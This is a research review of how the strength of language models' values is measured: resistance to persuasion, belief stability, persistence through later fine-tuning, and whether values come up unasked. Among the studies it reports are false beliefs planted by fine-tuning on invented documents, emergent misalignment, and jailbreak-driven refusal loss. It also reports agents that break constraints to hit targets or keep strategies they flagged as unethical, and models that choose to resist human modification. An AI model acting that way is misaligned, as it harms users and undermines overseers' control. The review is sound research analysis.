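If resistance measures strength, a weak position should show signs of weakness before it is challenged. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exam questions from 57 subjects and kept those that a model answered correctly. They then showed the model an argument for a wrong answer, introduced only by a remark that this reasoning supported another choice. Flip rates ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The signs were there in the first answers, since those that later flipped were longer and contained more hedging words than those that held.

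So a model's phrasing may be some indication of how firmly it holds an answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues treat the link as descriptive, and a question's subject may explain part of it. The flip rate was highest for questions on moral disputes, at 80.8 per cent, and lowest for elementary mathematics, at 20.9 per cent. Models may hedge more on questions with several defensible answers.

When models faced arguments written by other models, the identity of the challenged model accounted for 76.7 per cent of the variance in flip rates and the subject for 9.3 per cent. This makes it harder to tell from flip rates which of one model's values are strong, since a flip rate may mostly reflect how easily the model changes its position in general.

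Refusing to argue for a falsehood is a kind of action and another apparent sign of commitment, but here it did not go with resistance to the same falsehood. Before the challenges, the researchers asked each model to write the arguments for wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3 per cent of these requests, more than any other model, yet gave way most often when challenged. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1 per cent and was among the harder models to persuade.

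Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether remarks were hateful, then tried over four rounds to persuade each model of the wrong answer. In one version, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Models were more likely to give way when their initial confidence was lower, and their confidence fell from round to round before they changed an answer. But the answers that changed had an average initial rating of 4.2, so a high rating did little to prevent a change.

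Asking for the rating also affected resistance, lowering the average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen 2.5 7B on hateful remarks, the score fell from 61.1 to 4.9 per cent. For Mistral 7B on medical questions, it rose from 4.7 to 28.1 per cent. Huang, Kwak and An had expected a gain, because people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to defend it better. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore change the resistance that the next question is meant to measure.

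Their resistance score is also flawed because it counts questions the model got wrong at the start as resisted. The score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong, so a model that knows less can look firm because it has fewer right answers to lose.

A test with only one challenge can also be misleading. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four models with a second counter-argument. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least in the first round (23.6 per cent), but its answers worsened in 31.6 per cent of cases in the second. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 often recovered instead (47.0 and 50.9 per cent).

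### How a belief holds up beside others

Arguments often work by drawing on something else the model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore separates how probable a model finds a claim from how well the claim holds up beside the model's other beliefs. In the paper's example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

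They define the graded stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

γ is the share of claims x for which Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x, stays above t. The claims x are all those in the test, other than P, that the model accepts or is undecided about. The threshold t is the lowest probability among the statements the model counts as true. If there are 1,000 claims x and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 880 of them, γ is 0.88.

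Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes, small classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. Across 12 models and three kinds of statement, a belief's own probability typically explained 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in γ. The idea resembles Dalege and colleagues' network account of human attitudes.

To test whether γ predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They challenged each belief three times and recorded the average change in the probability of the model's first answer. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This is less impressive than it sounds:

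- The median difference was between 0.011 and 0.026, or about one to three percentage points per challenge.
- The 95 per cent confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 combinations. It lay wholly below zero in one and included zero in the other 24.
- The 36 results are not independent, because the same statements and related models recur.
- Movement in either direction counted, so a belief that grew firmer under challenge scored the same as one that weakened by the same amount.

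The result therefore gives modest support to the idea that a belief's surroundings affect how steady it is. It is less clear whether the measure would work for values. A model may value privacy firmly and still put it aside when a life is at stake. Its support for keeping a secret would fall once the model learned of the danger, even though its values were consistent.

### Tests of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use resistance as one of three tests of whether a model has really taken in a fact. They gave models false beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, by stating the false claim in a system prompt, editing the network directly, or fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true.

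They then measured what they call belief depth:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in distant tasks. A model might write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The model might be told to distrust its training, asked to find errors in a text that repeats the false fact, or drawn into a four-turn debate with another model.
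- Internal similarity is whether probes find that the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for things it knows to be true.

Direct editing did poorly on all three tests. Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three unless the fact was absurd, such as a new law of gravity. However, a stricter probe could still tell most of the implanted facts from real knowledge. Models with the fact in their system prompt used it readily in their tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

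That last pattern counts against resistance as a general predictor of action, because the models still acted on beliefs that they gave up under argument. But nobody argued with the models during those tasks. Resistance may matter only when the situation gives the model a reason to give way, as the email about the customer's file does. Even the fine-tuned models were sometimes inconsistent. The one trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

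Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied similar tests to models playing historical figures. A model playing Charles Darwin might assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers wrote such a claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training was more intensive and taught the model the character's outlook through comparisons and self-descriptions. For contrast, the researchers included a model trained on bad medical advice that showed emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful views that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

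| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The training methods that made models defend their claims also made them reason from those claims, as the case for resistance predicts. The match is rough, though, because the character-trained models defended more claims than the misaligned one but reasoned from fewer. The statements also differed, since the misaligned model was given harmful or neutral false claims rather than a historical figure's beliefs. With only three kinds of training, any other difference between them could explain the pattern. Within the personas, a statement's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (r = .21).

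The study challenged the models with one line of doubt that contained no argument. Even so, the models with persona fine-tuning defended statements that were true, and that their character would have believed, only 64.9 per cent of the time. Some of their retreats from false claims therefore probably came from a habit of backing down, and are weak evidence that the models disbelieved them.

### From facts to values

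Most of this evidence concerns facts rather than values. Slocum and colleagues name normative beliefs among the things their study leaves out. A model that abandons a correct answer about baking because of a bad argument has made a mistake, but there is no answer key for whether it should abandon the view that privacy outweighs convenience. A model can also change its answer to a moral question without changing its values, because it has learned something about the case.

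*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025), the closest study to values, put 62 political propositions to four models and then presented arguments for or against each one. The models answered much the same way over repeated runs without arguments, but their answers shifted towards whichever side an argument took. After Llama 3.2 had given a view, an argument against the proposition moved its answer by an average of 1.44 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Answers can therefore be stable over repeated runs but change easily in response to arguments, so a study that measures only stability or only resistance may misjudge the other.

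Models held firm on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but readily changed their stance on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. A measure of strength needs this kind of variation to rank a single model's values. Kaur attributes some of the rigidity, on topics such as child abuse, to safety training. Those stances may still be strong, but a model may also have learned to repeat one approved answer whatever anyone says. The study was small and did not test whether the models acted on the stances they defended.

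A model may also change its answer out of deference to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Nikeghbal and colleagues removed overt disagreement from their challenges and still saw high flip rates, so deference cannot be the whole explanation. But they also found that the apparent source of an argument has an effect. When they told a model that it had written the opposing argument itself, the average flip rate rose from 48.7 to 55.7 per cent, even though the argument was the same.

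Conversely, stubbornness can make a weak value look strong. Huang, Kwak and An told GPT-4o-mini in its system prompt to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasion, and its resistance rose from 60.1 to 95.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on 400 examples of resisting persuasion raised it to 98.6 per cent. Neither step was meant to make the model surer of any particular answer. A developer could presumably train or prompt a model to defend its stated values in the same way, and those values would then score high on a resistance test even if the model had held them only loosely before.

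Sometimes a model is right to change its mind. As Dies and colleagues point out, a wrong judgment that resists all counter-evidence is very stable but unreliable. Nikeghbal and colleagues used only arguments for wrong answers, so every change in their data counts as a failure. Trust elasticity handles this better because it gives a low score to a model that changes its mind only for good evidence. For values, though, it is hard to say what would be equivalent to the randomised trial.

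The kind of argument also matters, because some arguments appeal to values the model already holds. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one agent tries to change another's answer to a moral problem, either with information or by appealing to the other agent's values. If a model agrees to disclose a secret because the other agent appeals to its concern for a patient, the change may show how strong that concern is. A researcher who measured only the model's stance on secrecy would record a weak value and miss the strong concern for the patient.

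As with entropy, arbitrary choices would make a useful comparison. If a model faces arguments of similar quality and abandons its choice between two fonts eight times out of ten but its stance on privacy only twice, a general tendency to resist argument can't explain the difference.

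## The case that a deep value survives further training

Unlike an argument, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Developers fine-tune a model repeatedly, for instance to improve its coding or teach it a company's procedures, using examples that may have nothing to do with values such as honesty or privacy. Persistence is how well a trained-in value survives this later training.

The case for treating persistence as strength starts from how a model learned the value. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, when a model learns from websites, books and other text. Developers usually teach the assistant's values afterwards, with a much smaller set of sample conversations. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue that teaching values this late can leave them as "a thin overlay". In an earlier blog post of the same name,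 the team wrote that values added late "can be routed around".

On this view, a value that a model learned from many kinds of text will be linked to many situations, including tasks that don't resemble questions about values. A value learned from a few thousand chats may be linked only to that style of chat, and later examples in the same style can easily overwrite it. Breadth of learning would then explain both why a value lasts and why it affects what the model does, so researchers could treat a value's persistence as a sign that it affects behavior.

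### Measuring retention

The standard test has four steps. Researchers instil a value, measure it, train the model on something unrelated and measure the value again. They also need a comparison model that goes through the same later training, because that training can raise or lower a score for reasons unconnected with the value. A retention ratio can then be defined as

R = (A2 − B2) / (A1 − B1)

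A1 and A2 are the value-trained model's scores before and after the later training. B1 and B2 are the comparison model's scores at the same points. R is 1 if the whole advantage remains and 0 if none does.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report results consistent with a deep value surviving further training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then went through ordinary instruction training with no animal theme. The researchers tested them on ANIMA, a set of 26 open questions on animal welfare, in which another model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it acknowledges an animal's capacity for pain.

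| Later training examples | Documents | Question–answer pairs | Difference | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Dividing each model's later score by its first one would be simpler but misleading. The document model's ratio would be 0.62 after 2,500 examples and 0.68 after 5,000, which would suggest its compassion had started to recover. The other model's ratio would reach 1.28, although the later training had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the format of the two sets of training data is responsible. Because both models had compassion training, R here measures how much of the documents' advantage survived, not how much compassion did.

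Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents was more robust than training on question–answer pairs. That is hard to reconcile with their results, because the documents' advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of further training, a tiny amount by industry standards. The comparison was also uneven, since the document model learned from about 27 times as many tokens of compassionate text.

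Another of their experiments is more favourable to the case. They compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on matched documents about urban density. The first model showed more compassion towards people, whom its documents never mentioned, and the difference remained after later instruction training.

### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

How much a value erodes may depend on what the later training is about. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that had learned compassion in midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and assistant training. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summarising and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 coding examples.

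On 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA, the model scored 60.2 per cent before the later training. It scored 35.7 per cent after the helpfulness examples and 65.2 per cent after the coding examples, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Seawell and colleagues think this is because helpfulness training competes with compassion for the same internal features, while coding training mostly uses others.

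A change in how the model writes could produce the same pattern. On a second test, of moral reasoning in uncertain situations, coding training raised the score from 58.0 to 71.9 per cent. Coding exercises teach little ethics, so the model probably learned to set out its answers more fully. The largest gap between the two fine-tuned models was in how openly they discussed trade-offs (69.6 against 24.0 per cent). Helpfulness training could likewise lower a moral score by changing the model's style. The study had no comparison model without compassion training, which is needed to calculate R.

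The evidence on reinforcement learning conflicts. In this method the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that it left compassion scores largely intact. Seawell and colleagues found scores of only 15.4 per cent after training for helpfulness and 30.3 per cent after training for coding, with just 1,500 prompts. Those figures cover 114 questions in several languages, so they can't be compared with the 60.2 per cent for English. But the starting model scored 38.6 per cent even on the non-English questions, which suggests that both kinds of training lowered the score.

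Timing may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its content about AI. Adding positive text about AI improved the models' scores for aligned behaviour, and the gains lasted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, and they suggest that this difference in timing may explain their different result.

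### Values present from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then added a short first-person comment to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, reflecting on each text in light of the constitution. The main models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

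One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on them only in a final phase, and a third never trained on them. All three then received the same assistant training, on 300,000 conversations whose answers followed the constitution.

The researchers used 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The model with early comments chose that action 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the model with no comments. On the AIRiskDilemmas stories, it chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model with no comments and 19 points less often than the one with late comments. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two put learning and creativity first. Minder and colleagues had found that only 42.8 per cent of the AIRiskDilemmas risk labels were clearly correct,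 and used only those.

Because the early and late models learned from the same comments, timing is the most likely reason for the difference. But Minder and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

Early learning alone was not enough. Before assistant training, the early model scored 52.1 per cent on the constitution test and the model without comments scored 49.3 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers used ordinary sample answers instead of ones written to match the constitution, the early model's particular advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. A value from pretraining may therefore have little effect until later training connects it with the assistant.

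Training the finished models on 60,000 examples from a collection of chemistry teaching material lowered every model's scores on both value tests, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Refusals held up much less well. The share of plainly harmful requests that a model answered on at least one of five tries rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the figure back to about 2 per cent and restored most of the value scores.

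The chemistry training also interfered with the measurement. Minder and colleagues normally read the probabilities of the answer letters, but after the chemistry examples the models tended to begin a sentence instead. In the early model, the letters' combined probability fell from 0.599 to 0.135. This model's accuracy fell from 66.7 per cent to 40.1 per cent in the usual format, a drop of about 27 points, but only to about 56 per cent, a drop of about 11 points, when the researchers gave it the opening of a sentence to complete. The original format therefore exaggerated the loss of the value, because the model had also become less likely to answer with a single letter.

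### Beneficial traits under harmful pressure

Training on chemistry examples weakens a value only as a side effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead tried to strengthen a model's values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5 per cent of the model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power. The model trained partly on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

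The behaviour that training rewarded mattered more than the topic of the conversations. A model that had the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant gain. Another that practised the traits only in conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects, such as deception and cheating on coding tasks.

The researchers then told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. Across five health tests, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful adviser raised both scores by nearly the same amount, so the trait model's smaller drop did not come from a general failure to follow instructions. But the trait data included health conversations, some with adversarial framing, so the model's training may have resembled this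 test.

Next they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table gives the fall in each score.

| Test | Fall for a model before reinforcement learning | Fall for the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's published rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

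The trait model learned to give worse medical advice, as intended, but much less of the harm spread to other subjects than in a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning. This test did not include a model given the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of any reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change. If so, the result is only weak evidence about the traits themselves.

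### The least that will change a value

Researchers can also judge a value's depth by how hard it is to shift. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed sorting values into four levels by the least intensive method that shifts them far enough: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or new pretraining. They applied the scheme to ten broad values in two small models.

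| Least intervention needed | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, benevolence, conformity | Achievement, hedonism, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, security |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Universalism, security | None |
| Fine-tuning | Power, tradition | Power, stimulation |
| Pretraining | None | Tradition |

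Unlike the other studies here, this one ranks a single model's values by how well they persist. But it measures resistance to deliberate attempts to change a value, and a value that a prompt can't change might still weaken under unrelated training.

The ranking also seems to depend on the kind of prompt. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues varied the situation described to a model, including its economic pressures and social norms. Power was among the values that shifted most, and benevolence hardly moved. In the table, though, changing power takes fine-tuning in both models, while a prompt is enough to change benevolence. The two analyses may cover different models, but power can't be called deep or shallow without specifying the method used to change it.

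### Whether the lasting values are the enacted ones

Only some of these studies measured anything like conduct after the later intervention.

| Study | Later intervention | What the researchers then measured |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Ordinary instruction training | Written answers to questions on animal welfare |
| Seawell and colleagues | Helpfulness or coding training | Written answers to questions on animal welfare and ethics |
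| Minder and colleagues | Chemistry training | Choices in stories, and responses to harmful requests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Training to give bad medical advice | Health answers and tests of misaligned behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts, reasoning and training meant to shift values | Answers to survey-style questions |

Zhang and colleagues asked the models about their values again. The ANIMA answers are closer to advice, because a model has to say what someone should do about a problem such as one on a farm or with wildlife. Giving health advice to a user counts as conduct, and so does answering a harmful request, since the text itself can help someone cause harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore have some of the best evidence that behaviour can persist. But they did not compare that behaviour with what the models said they valued, so their results can't show whether a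 lasting stated value is a better guide to action.

None of the five studies shows that models act more reliably on values that persist longer. Minder and colleagues' results come closest to a test, and they are discouraging. After the chemistry training, the models with early comments still picked the principled action more often than the others, but they were not clearly better at refusing harmful requests. Even before that training, the model with late comments was at least as good as they were at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Refusals seem to have depended more on what the model had learned recently than on what it had learned first.

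Minder and colleagues take the same results as evidence that values lie deeper than refusals. They also removed the part of each model's internal activity that drives refusal, and the early models again stayed ahead on the value tests. They may well be right about where values and refusals are stored, but for a company deploying the model, one that chooses well in a story and then helps with a harmful request still has a gap between its values and its conduct.

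A value that survives further training may be a bad one. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if early training produced a paranoid character by mistake, that character would probably be harder to remove too. Its author calls the evidence weak, but advocates of early training rely on the same mechanism. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that ordinary text about AI in the pretraining data made models more misaligned when they were told they were AI assistants.

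Lasting values could also make a developer's mistakes harder to correct. In Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, the early models did better than the model without comments in most categories of risk, most of all on risks such as deception and power-seeking. The exception was resistance to human attempts to modify an AI's behaviour or goals, where the model without comments chose the risky action least often.

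## The case that a value guides action when it comes up unasked

Most measures of strength start with a question about values, but users rarely ask one in ordinary work. A manager who tells an assistant to build a mailing list from old customer records will probably not mention privacy. If the model does not consider it either, its firm answers about privacy elsewhere will not affect the list. Fazio makes the same point about people in his account of accessibility.

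Researchers have to judge how accessible a value is to a model from the text it writes. Response times can't measure this, because a model does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. Researchers can count how often the model raises the value without a cue, or see how early the value appears in its reasoning, which is the closest equivalent to a response time. They can also check whether the values behind its short, forced-choice answers appear in its long, open-ended ones.

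All of these avoid a weakness of questionnaires. Asking a model how important privacy is brings privacy up, so a high rating can't show whether the model would have thought of it without being asked.

### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the two kinds of answer in five families of small models, before and after post-training. For the short answers, models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status publicly. The dataset lists the values behind each action, 301 in all. Nair and Wang then scored each value from the models' choices, using a rating method designed for team games and treating the values behind an action as a team.

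For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, and GPT-4o tagged every argument with values from the list. Each value then got a score for how early it appeared:

w(v) = −average(p/k)

Here p is the position of the first argument that expresses value v, k is the number of arguments in the response, and the average covers the responses that mention v. If honesty first appears in argument 2 of 10 in one response and 6 of 10 in another, its score is −0.4. A score closer to zero means a stronger preference.

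The short and long answers gave only weakly correlated scores, though post-training improved the match a little. Among the long answers, scores from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched scores from 5. Nair and Wang also drew ten long answers per question at a temperature of 0.9. The resulting rankings were more consistent after post-training, and more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for survey questions on subjects such as crime and automation.

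This seems to count against using short answers to predict what a model will raise when it writes freely, but the prompt told the models to put the arguments for their preferred values first. The order is therefore closer to a stated ranking than to a sign of what came up unasked. The score also ignores how often a value appears, so a value that comes first in a single response beats one that comes second in every response. And many of the 301 values overlap, such as "Respect for Personal Space" and "Respect for Boundaries", which makes the tagging noisy and would lower any correlation.

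Values that models chose more often in the forced choices also appeared in more varied arguments in the long answers, so the variety of arguments mentioning a value may reflect preference better than the order of mention does. The amount of detail is not a better measure, since arguments for less preferred values tended to be more specific, partly because models added counter-arguments to them.

Nair and Wang also repeated the forced choices with the values behind each action written into the prompt, and counted how many decisions stayed the same. Post-training generally raised that share, though not in Llama 3 8B. If naming privacy in the prompt changes a decision, that suggests the model had not given privacy the same weight unprompted. An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, because the model may have considered privacy already or may give it little weight either way.

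### Values in real conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 real conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude models then listed the values in each conversation. They found 3,307 different values in all, and an average of about four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). Three-quarters of the values each accounted for less than 0.04 per cent of occurrences.

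For these figures, Huang and colleagues counted any consideration that appeared to influence a reply, so a reply that set out several sides of a dispute could count as expressing fairness without using the word. When they extracted only the values Claude stated outright, ethical and epistemic ones such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty dominated, and Claude stated them more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted.

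How often a model mentions a value is a flawed measure of the value's strength, and a lack of mentions is only weak evidence that the model lacks the value. A model that always protects users' data has little reason to talk about privacy until someone asks it to do otherwise, so a value can guide thousands of routine replies that hardly ever mention it.

Claude can also mention a value because the user did. When Claude supported users who expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. A value that Claude raises against the user's wishes is therefore better evidence of its own priorities than one it repeats from the user.

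Raw mention rates are even harder to compare when users bring different topics. Suppose two companies use the same model, which brings up privacy in 72 per cent of conversations about personal data and 2 per cent of all others.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about personal data | 4,000 | 500 |
| Other conversations | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Replies that raise privacy | 3,000 | 550 |
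| Mention rate | 30% | 5.5% |

The model at Company A appears to care about privacy five times as much, but only the customers differ. To correct for this, a researcher can compare mentions within each topic with the number to expect if topic made no difference. Huang and colleagues used this statistic, called an adjusted residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E·(1 − p)·(1 − q))

O is the observed number of mentions in a topic, E is the expected number, p is the value's share of the whole table and q is the topic's share. At Company A, privacy comes up in 30 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent are about personal data, so E is 1,200. O is 2,880, which gives an r of about 75. In the study, an r above 4.33 counted as significant.

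By this method, Claude raised "healthy boundaries" disproportionately in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. But r also grows with sample size. With a tenth as many conversations at Company A and the same percentages, r would be about 24. It shows how clearly a value is associated with a topic, not how strongly the model holds that value.

A better way to compare models would be to apply each model's rate per topic to the same mix of topics. In the example, if half the conversations are about personal data and half about other matters, the rate is 37 per cent at both companies.

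Judging a model by its actions also requires a base rate. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested ten models as booking agents for users who never mentioned animal welfare. An agent that picked at random would avoid animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time, because 65 per cent of the available experiences did not involve it. A model that avoids it at that rate has therefore given no evidence of concern for animals. A lower rate is not evidence of hostility either, since the test made the harmful option the closest match to the user's request.

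### From reasoning to advice

Rakshit and colleagues built VALDI (May 2026), a framework that traces a value from a model's reasoning into its advice. They collected 4,941 requests for advice that named no values. A model first rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values. In separate runs it wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. The system prompt defined the ten values in both cases, so this only partly tested whether a model mentions values unprompted.

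Reasoning first did not reliably improve the match between models' ratings and their advice. On a subset of 500 requests, the match fell for three of four models, for instance from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, and rose only for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.477 to 0.498. Random labels would score about 0.30.

Rakshit and colleagues also counted how often each value appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning and whether it remained in the advice. The last two columns below are percentages calculated from those counts.

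| Value | GPT-4o encourages it when asked | It appears in the reasoning | Having appeared, it stays in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 81% | 89% | 68% |
| Self-direction | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Universalism | 58% | 33% | 51% |
| Benevolence | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| Tradition | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Achievement | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| Conformity | 26% | 58% | 35% |
| Hedonism | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| Power | 0.4% | 21% | 17% |
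| Stimulation | 18% | 20% | 17% |

The values GPT-4o endorses when asked clearly differ from those it considers in a case. It encouraged benevolence in 82 per cent of its ratings, but benevolence came up in only 45 per cent of its reasoning. Conformity came up more than twice as often as GPT-4o encouraged it. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because GPT-4o rated textbook definitions while the judge, another language model, applied narrower ones. For benevolence, the judge counted advice that put a particular friend or relative first, but not general kindness.

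A value appeared in the advice 9,953 times, and in 94 per cent of these cases it had already appeared in the reasoning. This partly supports the case, because values rarely affected the advice unless they had come up beforehand, as accessibility would predict. But coming up beforehand was often not enough, since only 47 per cent of the values in the reasoning also appeared in the advice.

Rakshit and colleagues call the losses "suppression" and treat them as part of a failure they name pseudo-deliberation. Some of the losses probably result from sound deliberation. A model that weighs excitement against safety and recommends the safe job will leave excitement out of its advice. Some may also arise because the judge had four steps of reasoning in which to find a value but only one reply.

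The four values that GPT-4o encouraged most often were also the four most likely to stay in the advice. This result is more favorable to the view that stated values guide action than the overall match is. But a value counted as staying even if the advice went against it.

### Considerations that models miss

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that most moral tests can't detect when a model overlooks a consideration, because the scenario points it out. These tests therefore miss moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally from unfiltered information. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot et al., 2026) tested this ability by adding distractions to 1,000 short moral cases, such as irrelevant details, emotional stories or an unrelated chat history. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without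 the distractions. The number of features changed, but their content stayed much the same.

So current models can find moral features in a noisy text when asked. The evidence that they look for these features while doing something else is weaker. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered questions about privacy better than they respected it when acting as agents.

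*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets, then asked the same models, in a separate role as judges, to assess what they had done. Of the eleven models, only Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations. The other ten committed 275 and called 233 of them (85 per cent) unethical. Individual models called between 67 per cent (Llama 4 Maverick) and 96 per cent (Qwen3.6 Max Preview) of their own violations unethical.

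These models had the relevant standard and could apply it when asked. The rate alone doesn't show whether the standard failed to come up during the task or came up but was outweighed by the target. The rate also has to be compared with the rate for acceptable runs, because a model that condemned everything it did would score 100 per cent.

Dividing a task among agents can also keep some of them from seeing a relevant consideration. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave a lending task to single agents and to groups. Single agents saw the whole task, discussed its ethics in their reasoning and refused more often. In the groups, the agents handling financial projections or market research never saw the ethical issues that others had raised.

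### Whether the mention does any work

In those groups, raising a concern often changed little. Some agents flagged an unethical strategy, but the final proposal kept it and added caveats or compliance language. *Principled Under Pressure* also cites reports of single models that acknowledged an ethical violation in their own reasoning and then committed it anyway. Counting mentions of ethical concerns would make all of them appear to care about ethics.

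Even when a model mentions a value and then acts on it, the mention may not have caused the action. The request may have led to both, or the model may have chosen the action first and mentioned the value to justify it. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

Rakshit and colleagues did something close to this when they tried to repair GPT-4o's advice. One system corrected the reasoning until its values matched the model's earlier ratings, then had GPT-4o write new advice from it. After two rounds the match rose only from 0.432 to 0.444. Another system rewrote the advice directly, without the reasoning, and raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577. If the values named in the reasoning had largely determined the advice, correcting them should have helped much more.

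The comparison gives an advantage to rewriting the advice, because the same kind of judge guided the edits and scored the result. People who didn't know which system had produced the advice preferred the version written from corrected reasoning in 57 to 60 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference. This suggests some influence, but they judged only 60 scenarios.

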